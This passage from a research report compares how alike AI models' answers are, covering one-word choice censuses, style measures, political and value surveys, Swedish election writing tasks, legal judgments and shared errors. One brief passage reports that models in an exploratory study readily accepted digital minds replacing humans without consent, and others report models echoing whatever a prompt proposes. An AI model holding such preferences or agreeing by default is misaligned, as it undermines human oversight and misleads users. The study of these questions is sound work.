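The natural baseline for judging whether a second assistant adds anything to the first is to ask the first one again. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, two answers to the same question were 0.101 apart on average when they came from the same model and 0.176 apart when they came from different models. Switching models therefore produced about 75% more distance than asking again, although both distances are small beside the 0.895 between randomly paired answers. This baseline can mislead when models become more repetitive, because each model's own answers move closer together and its rivals then look more distinctive, even if the distance between models hasn't changed. An assessor should report both distances rather than just their ratio.

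Pairs of answers with different ideas are the better baseline for testing whether models share the same ideas. Researchers have to decide what counts as a different idea, and a definition that includes small differences will make the models look more varied.

Testing whether AI is narrowing what a society hears requires comparing models' answers with human ones. The human answers should come from people who answered the same questions under the same length limits, without using AI. Older answers are less likely to have been written with AI, but they may be in the models' training data. The choice of people also matters. A hundred strangers are a demanding standard, because hardly anyone consulted that many before assistants existed. People read an encyclopedia entry, a newspaper or the first few search results instead. The fairest baseline for assessing lock-in may be the variety in the sources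 that assistants are replacing, which none of these studies measured.

Whatever the baseline, the assessor should first test the score on the questions being studied by writing some pairs of answers that agree and some that disagree, then scoring both. If the opposing pairs also score around 0.8, embedding similarity can't detect disagreement on those questions, and the assessor needs a method that records which side each answer takes. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because people who write opposing answers on purpose tend to make the disagreement more obvious than assistants do.

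## Comparing models by exact choices and by separate features of text

An embedding score reduces two whole answers to one number, which doesn't show what the answers have in common. Researchers can avoid this by asking for answers so short that any two either match or don't, or by keeping the long answers and measuring content, wording and layout separately.

### The One-Word Census

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, tested 105 models from more than twenty developers on 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The categories ranged from cheeses to philosophers, and one prompt, "Pick a word," named no category. With few exceptions, each model answered each prompt eight times, always in a fresh conversation. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants, then counted exact matches.

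In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all the answers. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and the Sahara 99% for deserts. In the median category, the top answer's share was 58%. When models could pick any word in English, 46% of their answers were "serendipity".

The models still largely agreed when Parikh dropped the demand for a single word and took the first answer each model committed to. Oak still led with 95% of trees, though rose fell from 93% of flowers to 85%. Small models did not cause the agreement, since 31 categories had an 80% answer among the 87 models from major American, Chinese and business-focused developers, slightly more than in the full set.

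Models that avoid the most common answer mostly choose the same alternative. When asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard, and when asked for an inventor, 95% of the answers other than Edison were Tesla. Models also converged when asked for something unusual. In an earlier round with 44 models, durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers to "Name an unusual fruit."

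Parikh used a database of word frequencies to test whether models simply repeat the most common words in their training text. Frequency has some influence, since more common words tended to get more answers within a category, but it doesn't explain why one answer dominates. The top answer was the most common word among the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Serendipity" ranked 113th by database frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answers would have had an average share of 12% instead of the actual 63%.

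People also have favourite answers, so Parikh compared the models with a study from around 2004 in which American undergraduates listed members of categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students, but it appeared in 3 of the models' 828 answers.

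One exception was countries, where 66% of students named the United States and the models spread their answers over Japan, France and others. The tasks differed, since the students wrote lists and the models gave one word. But the students were a narrow group, and a broader sample of people would probably have varied more.

### Scoring each model's originality

Parikh also measured how conventional each model is with a score called surprisal, which is high when a model gives answers that other models rarely give. For an answer a, the score is

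s(a) = −log₂ [(count of a among other models' answers + 1) / (N_other + V)]

where N_other is the number of answers from all the other models and V is the number of different answers in the category. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that nobody else gave.

Suppose the other models gave 28 answers: 15 oaks, 7 maples and 6 pines. The model being scored said oak six times, maple once and willow once. Adding one to the count for each of the four trees raises the total from 28 to 32. Oak then scores −log₂(16/32) = 1 bit, maple scores −log₂(8/32) = 2 bits, and willow scores −log₂(1/32) = 5 bits. The model's average is (6 × 1 + 2 + 5) / 8, or about 1.6 bits. Each additional bit means that the answers are, on average, half as likely to come from the other models.

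The real scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. The most conventional models were mostly the major developers' main assistants. American frontier models averaged 1.54 bits and models from Chinese developers 1.59, while models that hobbyists and small companies had tuned to have a personality averaged 2.50.

Some of the originality comes from random sampling. Models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Parikh repeated the test with the temperature at zero, where a model should always give its most likely answer. WizardLM-2, one of the most unusual models, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of all. Its most likely answers were the same as the other models', and it had only been giving less likely ones more often than they did. Phi-4 also dropped, to 3.32, but remained the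 most unusual.

Other models have stable preferences of their own. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while most models named cheddar. The temperature test can't confirm this stability for every model, because 47 of the 105 ignored the setting, including all the Claude models. Parikh therefore also scored only each model's most frequent answer, and Claude Fable 5 still scored well above Claude Sonnet 5, at 1.81 bits against 1.08.

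The models' scores also depend on how companies run them. Some models can reason before they answer. Parikh could switch this reasoning off in 25 models, and 22 of them were more conventional with it on.

### Where in training the shared answers appear

A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so Parikh could look for when a model starts to answer like the others. For OLMo 3.1 32B, surprisal was 5.88 bits after pretraining, 2.44 after instruction tuning, 2.18 after preference optimisation and 2.15 after final reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning also made the largest difference in the two other models with published stages, and in one of them the later stages moved the answers slightly away from the consensus.

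The size of that first drop is misleading, because a base model often fails to answer the question. Parikh therefore checked which of about six popular answers each base model gave the highest probability. It was the other models' most common answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Instruction tuning did not raise that share. The tendency to favor oak seems to come mostly from pretraining, and instruction tuning makes the model actually give that answer.

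The OLMo base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after instruction tuning it was the top answer, at 14%. The tuning data included a simulated tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" most often. The model may have learned the answer from those examples, but nobody has retrained it without them to find out.

### Measuring 25 features separately

One-word answers leave out nearly everything people read in a chatbot's reply. Qiu and colleagues compared full replies on 25 measures, including shared phrases, grammar, length, emotional tone and the use of lists. They tested 18 models on 279 open-ended questions and collected at least 30 usable answers from each model to each question.

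Since the measures use different units, the researchers put them on a common scale:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

D_within is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same question. D_between is the distance between answers from different models to the same question, and D_random is the distance between answers picked from the whole collection. If N is 1, switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. If N is 0, two models' answers to the same question are as far apart as randomly chosen answers.

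| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

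BLEU is a machine translation score based on how many short runs of words two texts share. The low score between rival models means that they rarely use the same phrases. This is weak evidence that their ideas differ, because "time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" express much the same idea but share almost no phrases.

The high N for embeddings depends on a lenient baseline like the hivemind study's, in which the two answers in a random pair mostly respond to different questions. With Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline, a distance of roughly 0.28 instead of 0.895, N would be about 0.6. Their figure came from other embedding models and much shorter answers, so this calculation is only illustrative.

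Embedding scores also leave out much of what people notice. The annotators' ratings of form depended most on whether both answers used lists, which barely affects embedding scores. The two answers that scored 0.852 even contradicted each other. Both explained what a "linear graph" is (a row of points joined by lines), but one correctly said that the two end points have one connection each, while the other said that every point has two, which would make a ring. The annotators are an imperfect standard too, since they agreed much less about meaning than about form.

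### Are new models more alike than old ones?

Qiu and colleagues compared one release per year, from 2024 to 2026, from each of five open-weight families. Over that period, answers from the same model generally became more alike. The distance between them changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those. The distance between different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those.

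Most of the largest increases were in style. Models differed far more in whether they ended with a stock phrase such as "Let me know if you have any questions", and in how varied their vocabulary was. Several of the 25 measures overlap, so the 14 out of 21 are not all independent evidence that models have become more diverse.

The 9.6% rise in sentence-by-sentence distance is the most relevant to diversity of viewpoint, but part of it may have occurred because the models' answers also came to differ more in length. The extra sentences in a long answer may have no counterpart in a short one.

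Studies that rely on embeddings point toward convergence. Patel and colleagues found it on creative tasks, and *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) found it on 10,000 prompts from public benchmarks. In the second study, later models were closer to other developers' models than earlier ones were, and the trend held with a different embedding model. However, many benchmark questions have a right answer, so models can converge on them by making fewer mistakes. The study also included GPT-2, from 2019, which was the oldest model and by far the most unusual, so it may account for some of the trend.

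In the One-Word Census, newer releases tended to be more conventional. Across 58 models from six major developers, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27. But developers sell models in tiers, from small, cheap ones to flagships, and the mix of tiers changes from year to year. When Parikh compared models only with others in the same tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

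The average combines opposite trends. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional. Claude models did too at first, but several of the latest ones moved back. Without Claude, the correlation is −0.40 even after controlling for tier, but this figure is less trustworthy because Parikh chose to exclude Claude after seeing the results.

| Study | What it compared | Change across releases |
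|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Embeddings of answers to creative and open-ended prompts, 68 models | Closer together |
| Qiao and colleagues | Embeddings of answers to benchmark questions, 32 models | Closer together |
| Qiu and colleagues | 25 features of open-ended answers, 15 open-weight models | Closer on 7 measures, further apart on 14 |
| Parikh | One-word choices, 58 models | No clear overall trend within tiers |

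These results can all be true, because the studies measured different things. The evidence that models are settling on the same broad topics is the strongest, because it covers the most models. The evidence that they make more varied points about those topics comes from only one measure and fifteen small models, and popular assistants may have changed differently. None of the four studies tracked whether models take the same side on disputed questions.

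### Recognisable models with similar answers

Models can share a favourite answer and still be easy to tell apart. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals and similar one-word answers in four languages. The frequencies of those answers identified a model's family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. On full answers to benchmark questions, Qiao and colleagues found that 21 of their 32 models were closest to another model from the same family. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, report that a recognisable trace remains after paraphrasing.

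This is a reason to count several models from one family as fewer independent sources of viewpoint than there are models. It doesn't show that the families hold different views, just as a difference in handwriting doesn't show that two letters say different things.

Some habits of model families do affect what a user hears. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), Parikh put models under pressure, for example by having a user insist that 5 × 9 = 54 or beg for a backdated doctor's note. Anthropic's models were more likely than most to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and offer an alternative. Google's models cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model. Two assistants that both answer "oak" when asked to name a tree could therefore respond quite differently to a user who wants to quit a job to trade shares.

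### What a one-word choice reveals about viewpoints

The census is most relevant to the range of ideas and examples that models offer. Whether a chatbot says oak or maple doesn't affect anyone's view of the world, but if students ask for an inventor and nearly all hear of Edison or Tesla, other inventors get less attention, which is a modest loss. It would matter more if models were equally uniform in the causes they give for a recession or the thinkers they recommend on justice, but the census didn't cover those.

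When a choice is arbitrary, models can favor the same options without sharing a belief about them. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) describes a test in which models had to answer multiple-choice questions about random strings of characters. Their choices were correlated even though there was nothing to know.

Small changes in wording can also change the choice. In the census, "Name a gemstone" produced diamond 30% of the time, but "a precious stone" produced it 88% of the time. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had five models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented cities, using 50 versions of the question. All five favoured larger numbers and recently popular names, but seemingly trivial rewording could change which features mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name listed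 82% of the time. If an assessor always listed "expand the car-free streets" first, a model's preference for the first option could look like a political position.

The models' default choices also vary with language. When Parikh asked for any word in 44 languages, "serendipity" was the most common answer only in English. Models favoured the word for sun in Russian and Spanish, for peace in Hebrew and Arabic, and for cat in Japanese and Polish. A test in English may therefore miss variety across languages, but it may also miss that people who share a language all get the same default.

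The census suggests that consulting several assistants can produce different answers. Asking the same assistant again adds little, because most of the major developers' models gave only one or two different answers in eight attempts. In the median category, where the top answer has a 58% share, three models picked at random would all give it only about 20% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58). For trees, where oak has a 95% share, all three would give that answer about 86% of the time. The real chance of agreement is probably higher, because people don't pick assistants at random and the popular ones are more conventional than the average model.

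### Adapting the tests to disputed questions

An assessor can borrow Parikh's method by having models choose among positions instead of trees. For car-free streets, the options could be broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, no change and letting cars back in. Each model should answer many times, with the options in different orders and the question in several wordings and languages. The assessor should report each model's most frequent choice separately from how often it chooses something else, so that random variation in one model isn't mistaken for disagreement between models.

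A forced choice can mislead by creating a viewpoint that users never see. An assistant that normally sets out all four positions fairly has to pick one, and ten such assistants might pick the same one. The assessor should therefore also ask the question without the options and have people record which positions each full answer supports. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values models expressed in answers of different lengths and found inconsistencies, so a short choice may not predict what a long answer recommends.

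Comparisons of full answers should report measures of content and measures of style in separate tables. Assistants could each have their own greeting, vocabulary and layout, and so score as highly diverse on most of the 25 measures, while all recommending the same policy. Sentence matching is the most useful of those measures here, but it can still match "the council should expand the scheme" with "the council should not expand the scheme", so someone has to read at least a sample of the answers.

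## Comparing models' political opinions and values

Reading full answers to record which positions they support is slow, so most researchers who compare models' politics give the models opinion surveys, make them choose between pairs of options, or set them writing tasks and have another model sort the results. The same model's politics can look quite different under each method.

### Opinion surveys

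*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback answered most like liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the study's design.

Many studies now take their questions from the World Values Survey, which for decades has asked people in many countries about religion, authority, family and trust. Researchers can place each country on a map by its average answers, then place a model on the same map. The Economist tested 25 models on the survey in July 2026 and found most of them in one region of the map, though far apart within it. A model's developer poorly predicted its position. Switching models could therefore change the values a user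 hears, but few models would come close to large parts of the range of human values.

The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported on a comparison of five model families, four of them American, whose answers were closer to Canadian values than to American ones. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 of the survey's questions to four models in English and two written forms of Chinese. The answers grouped more by language than by model, so translating a question could change the answer more than switching models did.

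Surveys also ask for answers that users rarely want, such as a rating from 1 to 10 of how important God is. A model that picks the middle of the scale may be expressing a moderate view or avoiding the question, and the rating alone can't show which.

### Choosing between two names

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses forced choices, which leave no middle option, to rank prominent people, companies and countries by how much each model favours them. The researchers show a model two names and ask, for example, which person it trusts more to do the right thing. The model gives a brief reason and picks one. It sees every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first name cancels out.

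The researchers turn the picks into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same mathematics as chess ratings. Each name i has a strength sᵢ, and the chance that the model picks i over j is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the picks, then rescales them so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a model would choose one country over another three times out of four, the odds are three to one and the gap is about 191 points.

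The approach comes from "utility engineering", which treats a model's choices as evidence of an underlying scale of value. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, language models' preferences form coherent systems, and this structure emerges as models get larger. This suggests that the choices aren't just noise, but it doesn't show that the same preferences affect what a model writes when nobody makes it choose.

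Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, report "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". This doesn't show how similar the models' rankings are overall, because two models could differ strikingly over a few names and still agree about nearly all the rest. The Center publishes the models' picks pair by pair, so an assessor can measure the similarity. If two models picked the same name in 85% of pairs and different names in 15%, Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, would be 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. A list that mixed widely admired people with notorious ones would raise this figure for any two models, because few of the choices would be close.

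The dashboard drops refusals, so a model that refused most pairs would get a ranking based on the few it answered. It also switches off the models' reasoning, which made most models less conventional in Parikh's census. SCAI's contributor profile *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) lists Hendrycks, one of the dashboard's creators, as a safety adviser to xAI for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity. The dashboard tests xAI's model, Grok, but this connection is less of a worry because the data are published and others can repeat the calculations.

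Forced-choice questions can also reveal agreement on unfamiliar topics. Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked models about the long-term future of AI and found their preferences "surprisingly similar". Their answers were fairly accepting of digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even when the humans had not agreed to it. Many people would object strongly to that. The models' answers differed more on human authority over AI. Gundlach calls the test exploratory, and it cost less than $20 to run, so the results do little more than justify studying such questions properly.

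### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

People ask assistants for help with a text more often than they ask for an opinion. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) therefore tested six models with writing requests in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular online voter guides and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 requests for texts such as a short speech, a LinkedIn post or a policy brief, and wrote neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of every prompt. The six models returned 146,350 usable texts in Swedish.

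Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. The researchers converted the labels to numbers from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each proposal. They prepared 540 texts for people to label as a check, but had not finished that check when they published.

The models differed a lot in how often they took a side. With neutral prompts, most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, while most of Grok's were balanced on only 9. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts gave only the case in favour.

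The models differed less in how they ranked the proposals. Bruinsma and colleagues correlated the models' scores across all 107 proposals. Based on their averages, the typical correlation among Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Mistral was 0.85, while Grok's correlation with those five averaged 0.63. Five developers from three countries therefore produced models that ranked Swedish policies in much the same order. Some of this agreement arises because almost anyone would find some proposals easier to support than others. Without a similar figure for Swedish voters, it is hard to say whether 0.85 is unusually high.

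The wording of the neutral prompts also favoured the proposals. The paper's example is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already suggests the answer. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. On average, the five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), though few people hold both views. A model's score on its own is therefore weak evidence of its politics. Differences between models are more reliable because every model received the same wording.

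The Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, were the closest party to all six models. This doesn't establish a shared political lean, because none of the differences between a model's distances to the parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The distances are also hard to interpret because the voter guides code each party at −2, −1, +1 or +2, never at 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text about everything would score 0 throughout and be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and the actual distances ran from 1.45 to 1.92. A party that rarely took strong positions would be close to such a model whatever the party's politics.

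Bruinsma and colleagues note that an American study with a similar design found that all its models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. With only two parties, one has to be closer, so that result is compatible with models being near the middle of Swedish politics.

The differences mostly disappeared when the prompt named a side. When asked, every model wrote a text against a proposal at least 97% of the time on average, and a text in favour 83% to 93% of the time. Users can therefore get the opposing case from any of the six models by asking for it, so the default matters most to those who don't think to ask.

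### Existing policies and new ones

A model's advice can also depend on whether a policy is already in place. Researchers at the University of Waterloo wrote 24 policy dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%, and presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new.

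In one example, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already the rule and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

Only 6.2% of the variation in the answers came from which chatbot was answering, so a rival chatbot would usually have the same bias toward whatever already exists. For lock-in, this bias is more worrying than a shared lean to the left or right, because it makes every policy harder to revise, including the bad ones. People often have this preference too, and it is often sensible, since a change can cause problems that nobody foresaw. The chatbots showed no strong sign of it when asked about recipes or home heating.

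In the Swedish study, by contrast, no model mostly opposed any proposal, although most of the proposals would have changed existing policy. This is probably because the Swedish prompts asked for a text, while the Canadian ones asked for a recommendation. A model might well write a speech supporting a new aviation tax but advise a minister against introducing it.

Even smaller changes in wording can affect models' answers. PsyPost reported on a study of moral dilemmas in which models' answers depended on whether the question was framed so that the answer was "yes" or "no". People's answers did not depend on this framing. The models also had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did.

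The values a model expresses change with the task, so any single score for them averages over very different situations. *Values in the Wild* (2025), which categorized the values Claude expressed, reports that they depended heavily on what the user wanted. "Healthy boundaries", for example, came up disproportionately often in relationship advice. More than half of the values expressed were practical or concerned with knowledge, such as accessibility and historical accuracy.

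### Models' legal judgments and people's

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compares models' judgments with people's on questions about what is legally reasonable. Courts often have to judge whether a delay, a cost or a precaution was reasonable without a fixed number to go by. The researchers asked 26 models 25 such questions, 20 times each, and also asked 500 people. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount and half the ideal one.

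The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones. On some questions, however, they were more favourable to governments and companies.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant for removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |
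| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

The models may sometimes have been recalling rules instead of judging. American immigration law sets a removal period of 90 days. Nearly every model answered 24 hours when asked how much notice landlords should give before entering, and several US states require that much. But no such rule sets how much carmakers spend on safety, so recall can't explain the whole pattern.

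The models also varied less than people on most questions. When asked what a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, the typical person gave an answer $75 away from the human median, while the typical model answer matched the models' median. Models varied more than people on immigrant detention, where the typical answer was 60 days from the group's median for models and 8 days for people. The figures include repeated answers from the same models, so part of the models' lower variation comes from individual models repeating themselves.

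Across all the questions, every model family's answers were closer to men's than to women's, and closer to those of white, older and better-educated people than to everyone else's. The differences were modest, but they were in the same direction for every family, so people whose judgments the models match less well would gain little by switching to another developer's assistant.

### Grok as a deliberate outlier

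LeCun's argument for many models works only if owners who want a model with a different viewpoint can produce one. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 after complaining that rival companies were training their assistants to be "woke", so its model Grok is the closest thing to a test of whether they can.

In the Swedish study, Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
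|---|---|---|
| Require health and school staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow the deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

Grok was more conservative than the other models on both gender proposals. A habit of agreeing with the prompt can't explain this, because the conservative position is to oppose one proposal and support the other. Across all the issues, though, Grok was about as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party.

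In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) found a similar gap using role play. They took eight models through 20 stories on subjects such as unions and free healthcare, each in four stages with growing pressure to take a side. Three AI judges scored the answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8.

The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer 15.5, so that score is a better midpoint for this scale than zero. Measured from there, the seven models were 9 to 23 points to the left and Grok was 23 points to the right. Grok was therefore about as far from balance as the most left-leaning of its rivals, which is hard to tell from the raw scores. Its scores varied so much between stories that its average was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so a user who chose Grok for a conservative view would often not get one.

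PsyPost reports that, in a study by Tijl De Bie and colleagues, Grok tended towards conservative nationalism and Gemini towards progressive values.

These studies give clearer evidence that Grok is different than of the reason for it. Khetan and Khetan quote a system prompt in which xAI tells Grok to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on political questions. The prompt does not ask for conservative answers. Bruinsma and colleagues reached the models through a service for developers and sent a single prompt each time, apparently without the public chatbots' system prompts. If so, Grok's lean comes at least partly from its training.

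xAI has not kept Grok's political behaviour steady from one version to the next. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. One score measured whether the tone was equally fair to both, and another measured how helpful the answers were. Of the seven leading models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average, 67.5%, and Grok 4.3 had the worst, 48.4%. Even-handedness isn't the same as being in the centre, so this doesn't show that either version was more conservative. It does mean that results for one Grok may not hold for the next.

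The same researchers showed that a small amount of training can change a model's political behaviour. After they trained a small Qwen model on roughly 1,000 prompts, its score for equal tone rose from 21% to 62%. They were aiming for balance, but a model's owner could probably use similar methods to give it a viewpoint.

Grok is therefore fairly good evidence that a developer can build an assistant with different politics, but much weaker evidence that the market is diverse. If five models take one position and Grok takes another, and people use all six equally, the effective number of positions is only 1.4. On many of the 107 Swedish proposals, Grok differed from the other models even less than in this example.

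### Which differences hold up

Grok's position to the right of its rivals is the political difference that has been found with the widest range of methods. It appeared in Swedish writing tasks and in English role play, which used different questions and different AI judges.

GPT's neutrality was less consistent. In the Swedish study it was the most balanced of the six models, but in role play it averaged 29, close to the middle of the seven left-leaning models. Role play made models commit much more firmly than direct questions did, with an average commitment of 4.5 rather than 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. A model that avoids taking a side in an essay may therefore still lean the same way as its rivals when a user presses it for a decision. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT, which makes this comparison less certain.

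Differences among the other models also vary from test to test. DeepSeek scored 37 in role play and Claude 25, yet the two had very similar profiles in Sweden. In The Economist's test, models were far apart within their region of the map. These results may all be correct, because two models can rate abstract statements about authority differently and still write similar essays about crime. But a user who chooses one of these assistants for its politics is relying on differences that may disappear in another kind of conversation.

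The similarities between models have held up better than the differences. Apart from Grok, the main models ranked Swedish policies in a similar order and leaned the same way in role play. The six chatbots in the Waterloo study also all preferred existing policies. Most of these results lack a human comparison, so it is uncertain how much narrower the models' range of political views is than people's.

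### Checking political differences

An assessor should use at least two methods on the same questions and the same model versions, and count a difference between models only if it appears in both. One method should involve something people ask models for, such as a speech or a recommendation. The assessor should also test the reverse of each proposal, so that a model that agrees with whatever the prompt proposes scores near zero instead of appearing to hold a firm view. For car-free streets, that means asking about both expanding the scheme and cutting it back, in a city that already has one and in a city that doesn't.

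Testing the public chatbots as well as the underlying models also helps, because system prompts can change the answers, but the chatbot results are harder to repeat.

Agreement between methods can mislead if they share a flaw. Both the Swedish study and *PoliticsBench* relied on AI models to judge the texts, and a judge with a political lean may score texts that share it as neutral. An assessor can test for this by giving the judge texts that people on both sides have accepted as fair. If the judge places those texts off-centre, as Khetan and Khetan's judges did, the zero on the scale does not mark the political middle, though the comparison between models may still be sound.

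## Testing whether models make the same mistakes and omit the same facts

Shared flaws also matter for factual questions, because agreement among several assistants is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes.

### How much agreement is worth

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the ideal case in 1785. If the members of a group are each more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Suppose five independent judges are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

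10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Five perfect copies of one judge always vote the same way, so their majority is right only 70% of the time.

Developers rely on Condorcet's reasoning when they run one model several times and take the most common answer. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) points out that a model tends to repeat its systematic mistakes on every run, so the votes aren't independent. Giving each run a different problem-solving strategy did not fix this.

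Different models fall somewhere between independent judges and copies. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 if two models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. For n models with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent sources is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Hidden Clones* (2026) credits the formula to Kish (1965). The formula gives the number of independent models whose average score would vary by chance as much as the real group's does. Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more models with the same correlation barely raises this number, which can never exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. It measures how much separate evidence the models' answers provide, unlike the effective number of viewpoints, which measures how evenly the answers are spread.

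An average correlation can still hide questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. In one market, all three get the first question right, and a different pair gets each of the other three wrong. In another, all three get the first question wrong, and a different model alone gets each of the other three wrong. The correlation between any two models' errors is zero in both markets, but only the second has a question that no model gets right.

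*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found hidden overlap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths questions (5.2%), compared with about 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed a question.

### Algorithmic monoculture

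In 2021, before chatbots became popular, Kleinberg and Raghavan studied shared mistakes in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. If two firms rank job applicants with the same algorithm and it misjudges a strong candidate, both firms miss that person. Two different methods, even if less accurate, might not both have made that mistake.

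In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers proposed the "component sharing hypothesis", which is that systems built from the same data or models will tend to give the same people the same results. Some applicants could therefore be rejected everywhere they apply.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) then tested this on about 4 million real job applications to 156 employers, all screened by algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed the screening for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. However, a simulation showed that every applicant would have passed at least one algorithm if they had applied for every position. The study shows that monoculture can do harm, but it provides little evidence about chatbots because these algorithms scored people on how they played online games between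 2018 and 2022.

In the hiring simulations in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a shared system that combined many algorithms did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. Accuracy depended more on the number of independent estimates than on the number of separate systems. But a combined system still carries a risk of lock-in, because everyone gets the same answer and nobody sees an alternative to any mistake that remains.

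### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes on multiple-choice tests. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

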